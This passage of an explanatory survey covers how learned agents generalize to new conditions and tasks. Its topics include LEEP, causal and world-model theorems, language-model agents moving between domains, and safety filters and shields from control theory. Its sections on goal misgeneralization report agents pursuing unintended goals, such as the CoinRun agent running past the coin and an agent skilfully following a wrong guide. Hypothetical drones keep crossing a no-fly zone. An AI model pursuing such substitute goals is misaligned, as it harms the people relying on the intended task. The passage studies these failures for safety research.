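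LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which agents had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. After training on 200 levels, it scored higher on new levels than PPO alone in three games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO did worse on new levels than the untrained random policy it had started from, while LEEP did not. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, so the gain did not come only from using several policies.

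The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these results test interpolation, not extrapolation. They also measure only reward. LEEP's rule for combining policies could be harmful under a safety requirement, because an action remains likely if one policy gives it a high probability, even if the other three almost never choose it.

Researchers have since applied the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) uses it to plan during deployment while accounting for what the recordings leave uncertain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also builds on it and describes it as "ambiguity-neutral", meaning that it weights possible worlds by their probability and adds no extra caution about poorly known ones. Large ordinary gains can therefore outweigh a rare disaster.

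*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) looks for doubt in a single policy. It runs the policy network several times with random parts switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign that the policy is unsure. The method then brings in a small language model to plan. (An agent could also use such a signal to stop or ask for help.)

### Similar environments can still be hard

It would be natural to expect little trouble when the new conditions are very similar to the old. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, worked out how similar they have to be. Let $H$ be the horizon, and scale the rewards so that no run earns more than 1 in total. Suppose that, for every state and action, two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$ in the reward and at most $\xi_{\text{tr}}$ in the probabilities of the next state. Then the total reward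 of any policy differs between them by at most

$$H(\xi_r+\xi_{\text{tr}}).$$

Over 100 steps with identical transitions, a reward difference of 0.0001 per step gives a bound of 0.01, so a good policy stays good. A difference of 0.01 per step gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing because it covers the whole scale.

At this second level of similarity, finding a policy that works across all the environments can be impractical. Malik and colleagues construct a family of environments that have identical, deterministic transitions and differ in reward by about $1/H$ per step, where $H$ is the horizon. Each environment is easy to solve separately, a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, and the learner can try any action in any state of a simulator. Yet the number of tries it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon or with the number of features that describe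 a state and action, whichever gives the smaller number.

The environments are trees in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end. The small differences in reward between environments make the path that works in all of them so hard to find that a learner may have to search nearly every path. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about $10^{15}$ paths. A similar result holds when the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly, which is closer to the case of the drone in a new wind.

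This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee based on similarity alone, but it doesn't imply that drones will fail in moderately new winds. Malik and colleagues prove that the search becomes manageable if one policy is nearly optimal from every state in every environment, not only from the start. Imitation learning similarly benefits from an expert that can show the right action after a mistake as well as before it. Their positive result applies only with identical, deterministic transitions and a way to estimate the best reward available from each state.

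### Robustness to many changes requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent has to know to cope with many different changes in its environment. It proves that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions alone. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside.

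The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs. Under change A, the first drug is better by $x$ units, and under change B, the second is better by $y$. If A happens with probability $q$ and B otherwise, the best choice switches where

$$qx=(1-q)y.$$

A doctor who switches at $q=0.25$ therefore acts as if $x=3y$. An observer can recover the probabilities in the causal model by testing many mixtures of changes. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

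The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its job easier, so any knowledge it needs here it also needs when it has to detect the change itself.
- The set of changes covers every variable in the environment, and includes random mixtures of changes.
- At least some changes in the environment alter the best decision.
- The agent's goal stays the same.
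- The agent's decision does not affect the environment.

The last assumption excludes the drone and most other agents that act over many steps. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption and shows how to apply the result to partially observable Markov decision processes.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions under these changes. Since this much robustness requires such a model, no training method can deliver it if the training data don't determine the causal structure. For example, if records show that a disease and a symptom occur together, we can't tell which causes the other without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that faces fewer changes, such as a drone that only has to cope with a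 few winds, to need only part of the causal model.

An agent with a causal model can also use it to infer what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a delivery rover that moves from a city with mild weather to a place with different friction and visibility. Under the proposed method, the rover assigns a probability to each combination of current state and possible change, and updates these probabilities after every observation. The paper proves that existing planning algorithms still apply. The result is theoretical and requires a correct causal model and a set of possible changes that includes the real one.

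### Why one shifted test can mislead

An agent that relies on a cue that merely correlates with the reward can do well in training and fail when the correlation breaks. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) describes an agent trained to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. The floor was sand whenever the reward was on the left and grass whenever it was on the right. The agent went to the correct end about 99% of the time. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, it did so only about half the time, because it had been following the floor. The agent had seen both floors and both reward positions in training, but not every combination of them.

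A second experiment shows why a single test of this kind may not be enough. Two agents had to collect a reward in a square room. One had trained with rewards anywhere in the room, the other only with rewards in the southern quarter. On rewards in the south, both succeeded almost every time. Déletang and colleagues then moved the reward around the room, which changed the layout but not the task:

| Position of the reward | Agent trained on the whole room | Agent trained on the south |
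|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

The second agent copes fairly well in the west but hardly at all in the north, so a tester who tried only one new position could draw very different conclusions depending on which it was. The 48% average across the three new positions hides the failure in the north. Déletang and colleagues observe that success falls with distance from the south, but west and east are equally far from it and differ by 20 percentage points. A tester who knew the results for the south, west and north therefore could not have predicted the result for the east from distance alone.

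They suggest dividing the range of conditions into regions, estimating the success rate in each, and subdividing regions where more detail is useful. A developer with a safety requirement would also have to count violations in each region, such as each group of unseen patients when testing an insulin controller.

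## Unseen tasks

A drone might have to fly to a new destination in familiar wind. It has learned how its thrust moves it and has been given the destination, so it lacks only practice at flying there.

The drone's policy takes the address as an input, and for a fixed address it is an ordinary policy. Training therefore has to produce a map from task descriptions to behaviour, but the training runs determine this map only at the training tasks. Slutzky and colleagues, for instance, trained their quadcopter on 30 target positions. Many maps give the same behaviour at those 30 positions, including a useless one that always sends the quadcopter to the nearest training position.

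What the network learns between those points depends partly on how developers describe the tasks. If an address is a pair of coordinates, the network can interpolate, because neighbouring addresses usually need similar flights. If it is an arbitrary customer number, the network can learn nothing about new addresses from the training tasks. Even with coordinates, interpolation can fail near the hospital, where a small change of address may require a route on the other side of the no-fly zone.

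A drone that reaches a new address on its first attempt shows zero-shot task transfer. In meta-learning, developers instead train the agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly, and they score it after a little practice on the new task. The drone could enter a no-fly zone during any of these practice flights, a problem that constrained meta-learning tries to address.

### What success at many tasks requires

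An agent that can carry out many new instructions must have learned something general about its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can use its choices to recover a world model, which they define as an approximation of the environment's transition function.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and does not act at random. Its goals consist of simple steps, such as reaching a state or taking an action now, at the next time step or eventually. A goal can chain several steps and offer alternatives, and its depth $n$ is the number of steps in its longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either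 repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent must be competent at all goals up to depth $n$. For each one, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could achieve. If a transition has true probability $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ in the recovered model then satisfies

$$|\hat p-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

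The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on what will happen. Suppose a drone's attempts to land on a small rooftop pad succeed with probability $p$, and it can always return and try again. An observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then make ten attempts of which at most $r$ succeed; or
- turn right first, then make ten attempts of which more than $r$ succeed.

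The drone does best by choosing the likelier alternative, and its first turn reveals which one it chose. If $p=0.7$, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore turns right for every $r$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can conclude that $p$ is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

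The error bound shrinks as goals get deeper. With $\delta=0.1$ and a true probability of 0.7, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. For rare events, the guarantee is much weaker relative to their probability. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times that probability. An agent can therefore be competent at all these goals without having learned that a one-in-a-thousand accident is possible.

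Agents that only pursue immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal for every goal decided by its next step and still reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent trained on more experience, it could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption, but its good average performance was evidently enough for the method to work in this small environment.

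An agent needs more knowledge to handle new conditions than to handle new tasks in a familiar environment. Richens and Everitt showed that robustness to many changes in the environment requires a causal model. For a new task in a familiar environment, a drone may only need to know that fog and a wet landing pad tend to occur together. It needs to know whether one causes the other only if someone changes one of them, for example by drying the pad.

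### Randomized agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that picks between two alternatives by coin toss always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. Below the limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound is looser than for a deterministic agent.

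Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose the drone chooses to bet on three successful landings in a row rather than on one failure, but on one failure rather than on four successes in a row. Then $p^3 > 1-p > p^4$, so $p$ is between 0.68 and 0.72.

The extension to partly observed environments is limited to goals about the true state, which the agent may be unable to see, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. After the first move, the policy in the proof acts at random until the required events happen, which works only because there is no time limit. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

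### A model is not a safety guarantee

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even an agent that does plan with its model may use it only to complete the task. An observer might work out from the drone's choices that a short cut crosses the no-fly zone, but the drone takes it anyway because its goal is only to reach the address.

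The theorem's goals do not include standing prohibitions, such as never entering the zone. An agent can therefore meet the competence condition and still cross the zone on every flight. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also excludes permanent damage, because a drone destroyed in a crash cannot return to its earlier states.

Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a capable agent's model of its environment and use it to check whether plans are safe. This would be useful where the agent understands its environment better than its developers do. But the checks would be least reliable for rare accidents, where the bound on the model's error allows errors larger than the accident's probability.

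### When the training fits more than one task

An agent may also learn a different task from the one its developers intended. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports that by the end of such training, the agent collects the coin about 95% of the time. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

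In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for. This can happen even when the reward is correct. In one game, only the coin earned points, but "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not distinguish between them.

The same ambiguity can affect an agent that is given an instruction, which the CoinRun agent is not. If every address in the drone's training had a painted landing pad, the drone would fly the same way whether it had learned to fly to the address and land there or to fly towards the address and land on the nearest pad. The difference would appear only at an address without a pad.

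The agent in the changed game still collected many coins, because they often lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Someone who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the agent was still trying to get the coin but had become worse at it.

Because the coin was next to a wall, the agent could also have learned to reach the wall, rather than to get the coin or go to the right. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than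 the part that chooses actions.

It is hard to predict which substitute an agent will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour.

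The choices of these 108 agents were still far from random. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and used some of the pairs to give each object a score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. Agents trained on one object and then another also continued to value features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent's latest training task is therefore not enough to predict what it will pursue.

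### How this differs from incompetence

The CoinRun agent's failure differs from a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference by comparing two failures of another agent. This agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the guide past every obstacle and repeatedly lost points. It could see the penalties but continued. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero, so this agent's skill made its result worse.

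Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only when an agent is capable of the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal. They provisionally define an agent as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. By this definition, an agent that could not quickly learn to collect a moved coin would lack the skill, and its failure would not count as goal misgeneralization.

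Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare the probability of the agent's path if it is pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the method put the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal at 99.99% for one that reliably went to its target's old location, and at 6.7% for one that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation is impractical in large environments because it has to consider every possible goal.

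The two failures need different remedies. More flying practice may help a drone that cannot control itself near the no-fly zone, but it will not help one that has learned to "keep right" instead of "stay out of the zone" unless the practice includes routes where keeping right leads into the zone.

### Training on cases that separate the goals

In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training still offers no guarantee against it. Suppose a run is worth at most 1 point and the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes right loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 points of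 the best possible score can produce this agent. In deployment, where the coin may always be somewhere else, the agent could score almost nothing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. An adversary searches for the levels with the largest regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the coin has a large regret whenever the coin is somewhere the agent doesn't go, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels. They prove that if the agent's worst expected regret is at most 0.01, its expected score is within 0.01 of optimal for every mixture of the available levels.

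The guarantee requires levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes, and a correct reward in those levels. In the paper's grid-world tests, existing methods based on regret were more robust than training on random levels, but they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. If developers have no level that distinguishes the goals, the agent must get information elsewhere, for example by asking for help.

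### Language-model agents in new domains

The same ambiguity can arise in language models without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something before answering". When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a pointless question first, such as what the value of 6 was.

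Agents built on language models also move between domains in which the tools, the states and the kinds of goal are all different. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in four text-based domains:

- ALFWorld, with household jobs such as slicing an apple;
- WebShop, a simulated online shop;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck;
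- SciWorld, with experiments in a simulated laboratory.

The researchers trained the model in one domain by reinforcement learning and tested it in the other three without further training. They repeated each experiment three times and averaged the last four saved versions of the model. Because the original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, they first gave it a supervised warm-up on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the training domain in bold:

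| Training domain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every agent improved in the domain it was trained on and got worse in all the others. Training on Sokoban reduced success in other domains less than training on ALFWorld did. This is surprising in SciWorld, because its tasks resemble ALFWorld's household tasks. Success there fell to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld and to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle.

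Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of the training domains. The first is how much information the agent has to process, measured by the average length of a state description. Descriptions averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other three domains. The second is how much planning a task needs, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt. Attempts averaged 33.9 steps in WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 in the other domains. SciWorld and Sokoban, which did the least damage overall, scored fairly high on both measures.

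Four domains are too few to establish the pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure is also crude, because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps and so partly reflects how often the model fails.

Another possible explanation is that the Sokoban agent forgot less because it had learned less. To check this, the researchers trained it for twice as long, which raised its gain in Sokoban from 35.7 to 68.4 percentage points. It still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld and WebShop agents overall, but its success rate in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld agent's.

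To test the effect of information more directly, they added irrelevant text to the states in half of the training runs, such as a remark that the wall is blue. For the agent trained on WebShop, success rose from 17.0% to 25.8% in ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% in Sokoban and from 13.8% to 15.5% in SciWorld. The benefit was smaller for the agents trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban, and a few scores fell slightly. Learning to ignore distractions seems to help, but the result does not show that longer descriptions explain the differences between the original domains.

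### Warm-up and reasoning

The supervised warm-up protected the domains it covered. Liu and colleagues compared the agents above with agents that skipped the warm-up and began with only a short period of reinforcement learning on WebShop. Training on Sokoban reduced WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in the agents without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in those with it.

The effect was reversed in Sokoban, which was not part of the warm-up. Training on WebShop barely changed the Sokoban success rate without the warm-up (from 12.5% to 12.8%), but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up. A developer who does not know where an agent will work therefore needs a broad mixture of warm-up data, since a narrow one can make performance in the missing domains more likely to drop during later training.

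Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect in some cases. After training on ALFWorld, the agent that reasoned before acting succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks, whereas one trained and tested without reasoning succeeded in 1.0%. Without reasoning, the agent trained on Sokoban improved more in Sokoban itself (by 60.7 points, compared with 35.7 with reasoning) but succeeded in only 9.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 20.0% with reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents without reasoning learn shortcuts that work only in the training domain. However, the agents trained on WebShop and SciWorld did slightly better in Sokoban without reasoning.

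## How control theory guarantees safety over a declared set

When training cases fit several behaviours, developers can't be sure which one an agent will show in a new situation. In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, the designer instead states the range of conditions the system may face, such as the strength of gusts or the grip of the road, and then proves that the system stays safe throughout that range, called the declared set. For example, a proof for a drone covers winds it has never flown in, as long as they are in the set.

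### Average gusts and worst-case gusts

Linear-quadratic control is the usual starting point. It assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus a random disturbance $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

The aim is to minimize the average of a quadratic penalty, $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, where $Q$ weights deviation from the target and $R$ weights control effort. If the disturbances average zero and don't depend on earlier ones, the best policy is $u_t=-Kx_t$. The matrix $K$ is computed from $Q$, $R$ and the matrices $A$ and $B$, which describe how the system moves.

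For example, let $x$ be the drone's sideways distance from its route in metres. Each action shifts the drone by $u$ and each gust shifts it by $w$, so $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, and the cost per step is $x^2+u^2$. The best $K$ is about 0.62, so a drone one metre off its route corrects about 62 centimetres in the next step. Correcting the whole metre at once would, on average, add more to the effort term $u^2$ than it would remove from the distance term $x^2$.

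This result is about an average and assumes the designer knows the equations. If the rotors moved the drone more than 3.2 times as far as the equations predict, each correction would overshoot by more than the original error, and the drone would swing wider and wider.

Robust control in the H-infinity sense replaces the random gusts with an opponent. (The name comes from the mathematical space that engineers use to measure worst-case effects.) The opponent can choose any sequence of pushes whose energy, meaning the sum of their squares, is bounded. For a drone that starts on its route, the designer looks for a policy that satisfies

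$$\sum_t (x_t^2+u_t^2)\;\le\;\gamma^2\sum_t w_t^2$$

for every such sequence, with $\gamma$ as small as possible. This amounts to a game over the difference between the left side and the right side. The controller tries to make the difference small, the opponent tries to make it large, and the bound holds if the controller can always keep it at or below zero.

In the drone example, the smallest possible $\gamma^2$ is 2, and the drone achieves it by correcting its whole error at every step. The two policies compare as follows, with costs given per unit of gust energy:

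| Policy | Average cost under random gusts | Highest cost under any gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 62% of the error (linear-quadratic) | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| Correct all of the error (H-infinity) | 2 | 2 |

The first policy does worst against long, steady gusts in one direction, which it never fully corrects. Protecting against them raises the average cost by about a quarter.

H-infinity control is one way to handle risk, and the set of disturbances the designer chooses affects how cautious it is. Slutzky and colleagues' quadcopter faced pushes of up to 20% of its weight at each of 100 steps. Measured in units of its weight, those pushes have a total energy of at most $100\times 0.2^2=4$. But the set of all disturbances with an energy of up to 4 also includes a single push of twice the quadcopter's weight, so a controller designed for that set would guard against a push that the experiment never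 included.

Neither method by itself keeps the drone out of the no-fly zone, because both limit only a sum. Squared deviations that add up to 9 could come from nine deviations of one metre or one of three metres. Avoiding risk requires a condition on each state.

### Staying inside a set

Let $f(x,u,w)$ be the next state, and let $W$ be the declared set of disturbances. A set of states $C$ is invariant under control if, for every state $x$ in $C$, there is an action $u$ such that

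$$f(x,u,w)\in C\quad\text{for every } w\in W.$$

If $C$ also contains no banned states, a drone that starts in $C$ can stay out of the no-fly zone forever by choosing such an action at every step. An invariant set is usually smaller than the set of permitted states. For example, a drone one metre outside the zone and flying towards it at full speed is still in a permitted state, but no action can stop it in time.

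Reachability analysis finds the states a system can reach. In the forward version, the designer starts with the current state, computes every state that could follow under some disturbance in $W$, repeats this for $N$ steps, and checks that no banned state appears. The backward version finds the largest invariant set. It starts with all permitted states and deletes each state from which no action keeps the system in the set under every disturbance in $W$. Deleting some states can make others unsafe, so the process repeats until there are no more states to delete.

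The computation needed for the backward calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. If the designer divides each variable into 100 values, a system with six variables has $10^{12}$ combinations to check. A full description of a quadcopter's motion needs twelve variables, which gives $10^{24}$ combinations.

A control barrier function avoids this search if the designer can find a suitable formula. The formula $h(x)$ measures the safety margin, so it is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. In every safe state, there must be an action $u$ with

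$$h(f(x,u,w))\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,h(x)\quad\text{for every } w\in W,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, a margin of 10 may fall to 9 in one step and then to 8.1, but it can never become negative. The controller only has to check the current state and the proposed action.

The hard part is finding $h$. Distance to the no-fly zone doesn't work as $h$ for a drone with momentum, because at high speed there may be no action that satisfies the condition. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for momentum by enlarging the safety radius around each obstacle by $d_0+v^2/(2a)$, where $d_0$ is a fixed buffer and $v^2/(2a)$ is the braking distance for approach speed $v$ and available deceleration $a$.

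### Filters that correct a learned policy

These conditions can also protect a policy that nobody has proved safe. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and replaces any proposed action that could lead to a violation. With a barrier function, the filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

A predictive safety filter looks further ahead and works like this:

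1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter computes every state the action could lead to under the declared disturbances.
3. From those states, it looks for a backup plan that avoids all banned states and ends in a known invariant set, such as hovering well clear of the zone.
4. If there is such a plan, the action goes ahead and the filter stores the plan. Otherwise, the filter carries out the next step of the plan it stored last time.

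If the drone starts with a valid plan, it therefore always has one.

In reinforcement learning, such a filter is often called a shield. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, define one for environments with finitely many states. Let $F(s,a)$ be the set of all states that could follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, including very unlikely ones, and let $D$ be the set of states from which a fallback controller can keep the agent safe. The shield allows $a$ only if

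$$F(s,a)\subseteq D,$$

and otherwise uses the fallback action. (In the paper, $D$ can change from step to step.) An agent that starts inside $D$ then never violates the safety requirement. The proof is short because it takes both the fallback controller and a model that includes every possible transition as given.

Safe replacement actions can still interfere with the task. Jin and colleagues point out that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or leave it stuck there, short of its goal. For example, a drone sent to an address directly behind the hospital could hover in front of the zone until its battery ran low.

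An alternative method checks several steps ahead. If the policy would become unsafe within those steps, the agent simulates how the policy and the shield would act together, updates its estimates of future reward and chooses the best safe action. In grid worlds, looking a short distance ahead could be enough to find the best path, even when the environment had changed since training and the agent had not been retrained.

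Filters have a considerable advantage on unseen tasks because the safety check does not depend on the task. If a drone has only learned to keep right and heads for the no-fly zone on a new route, the filter rejects that action just as it would on a familiar route.

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence for this kind of transfer. They trained a high-level policy to choose short-term goals for three agents among three obstacles, while a low-level controller restricted every movement to safe directions. The system then kept almost perfect safety rates with up to 21 agents or obstacles. The controller's safety rule depends only on positions, speeds and braking capacity, so it applies to the twenty-first obstacle in the same way as to the third. (The safety proof has assumptions of its own, and the measured rates were slightly below perfect.)

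The check is reliable under new conditions only if the declared set includes them. Some researchers therefore learn the filter's model from data, as in a shield for insulin dosing, or let the filter adapt during deployment. Others build filters that check the actions of language-model agents.

### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s. With a constant deceleration $a$, it needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. The designer declares that the brakes will achieve at least 4 m/s² on every road the vehicle uses. The filter therefore lets the policy drive as it likes until the obstacle is

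$$\frac{10^2}{2\times 4}=12.5\text{ m}$$

away, and then brakes as hard as it can. On a dry road that allows 4 m/s², the vehicle stops just in time.

On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 20 m. The filter still starts braking at 12.5 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{10^2-2\times 2.5\times 12.5}\approx 6.1\text{ m/s},$$

with more than a third of its original kinetic energy.

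The designer proved only that the vehicle would not hit the obstacle if it could decelerate at 4 m/s² or more. That is still true on the wet road, but the guarantee does not apply there because the vehicle cannot brake that hard.

A guarantee is false if the filter doesn't account for everything the designer declared. Suppose the designer also declares that the brakes may take up to half a second to respond, but forgets to include this delay in the filter, which still brakes at 12.5 m. The vehicle can then travel 5 m before it begins to slow down, and it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s even though the road fits the declaration.

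The two collisions happen at almost the same speed, but they need different remedies. A colleague could find the forgotten delay by checking the proof or by running tests on a dry road. Neither would reveal the wet road, because in that case the proof is correct and the dry-road tests would all pass, so somebody has to find out what the roads are like.

If the designer declared 2.5 m/s² from the start, the filter would brake at 20 m and the vehicle would be safe on both roads. However, the vehicle would also keep 20 m away on dry roads, where it needs only 12.5 m. To come as close as 12.5 m, it would first have to slow to 7.9 m/s. An icy road that allows 1 m/s² would require 50 m, and a declaration that covered every conceivable surface would not let the vehicle move at all.

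Sometimes no filter can guarantee safety over the whole declared set. If the gusts in the set can push a drone harder than its rotors can push back, an opponent choosing the gusts can eventually drive it into the no-fly zone from any starting point. The designer then has to declare weaker gusts or build a stronger drone.

The range of a learned policy's training data is somewhat like a declared set, but the policy's limits are hidden in the network's weights. Anyone can compare a declared limit such as "at least 4 m/s²" with a measurement of the road.

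### Hazards that are hard to write down

Speeds and distances are easy to put into a formula, but some safety requirements depend on what things are and what people use them for. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic safety and distinguishes it from physical safety, which means avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions and falls. The paper gives the example of a household robot told to clean the kitchen. The robot must avoid mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, even though nobody giving the instruction would think to mention this. Semantic safety also includes cutting up blueberries before giving them to a baby and keeping blankets off space heaters.

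A designer could try to ban every state in which one bucket contains both cleaning agents, as with the no-fly zone. The filter's state description would then have to include the contents of each bucket. The robot's cameras may show only two clear liquids, so the robot would have to read the labels and remember what it poured earlier. The rule would also not cover bleach and vinegar, which together release chlorine.

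Sinha and colleagues note that, in general, it is extremely hard to define a state space that captures both the physical and the semantic side of a scene, and infeasible to list every semantic rule. Context makes this worse, because the same action can be safe at one time and dangerous at another. For instance, switching off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

They don't draw a sharp line between the two kinds of safety. Hazards differ in how much the judgment depends on context and in how long the harm takes to appear. A collision can be predicted from geometry, and the damage is immediate. The blanket on the heater may take a while to catch fire, so a predictive filter that looks five seconds ahead would not detect the danger.

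This weakens the argument that filters transfer easily to new tasks. A delivery drone meets the same no-fly zone wherever it delivers, but a household robot's new task can involve substances and people that its designer left out of the state description. The proof may still hold for every state in the model even though the model omits the hazard.

Sinha and colleagues still see a role for control theory. Methods such as barrier functions and reachability analysis give strong assurances of physical safety, and engineers have used them successfully on autonomous vehicles, drones, four-legged robots and spacecraft. A robot must avoid physical hazards as well as semantic ones, since one that chooses the right cleaning product can still knock someone over while carrying it.

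One possible design places a planner that reasons about meaning above a controller that enforces physical limits. The two layers can interfere with each other even when each meets its own requirements. For example, a controller that jerks the robot's arm away from a person might spill the bleach the robot is holding.

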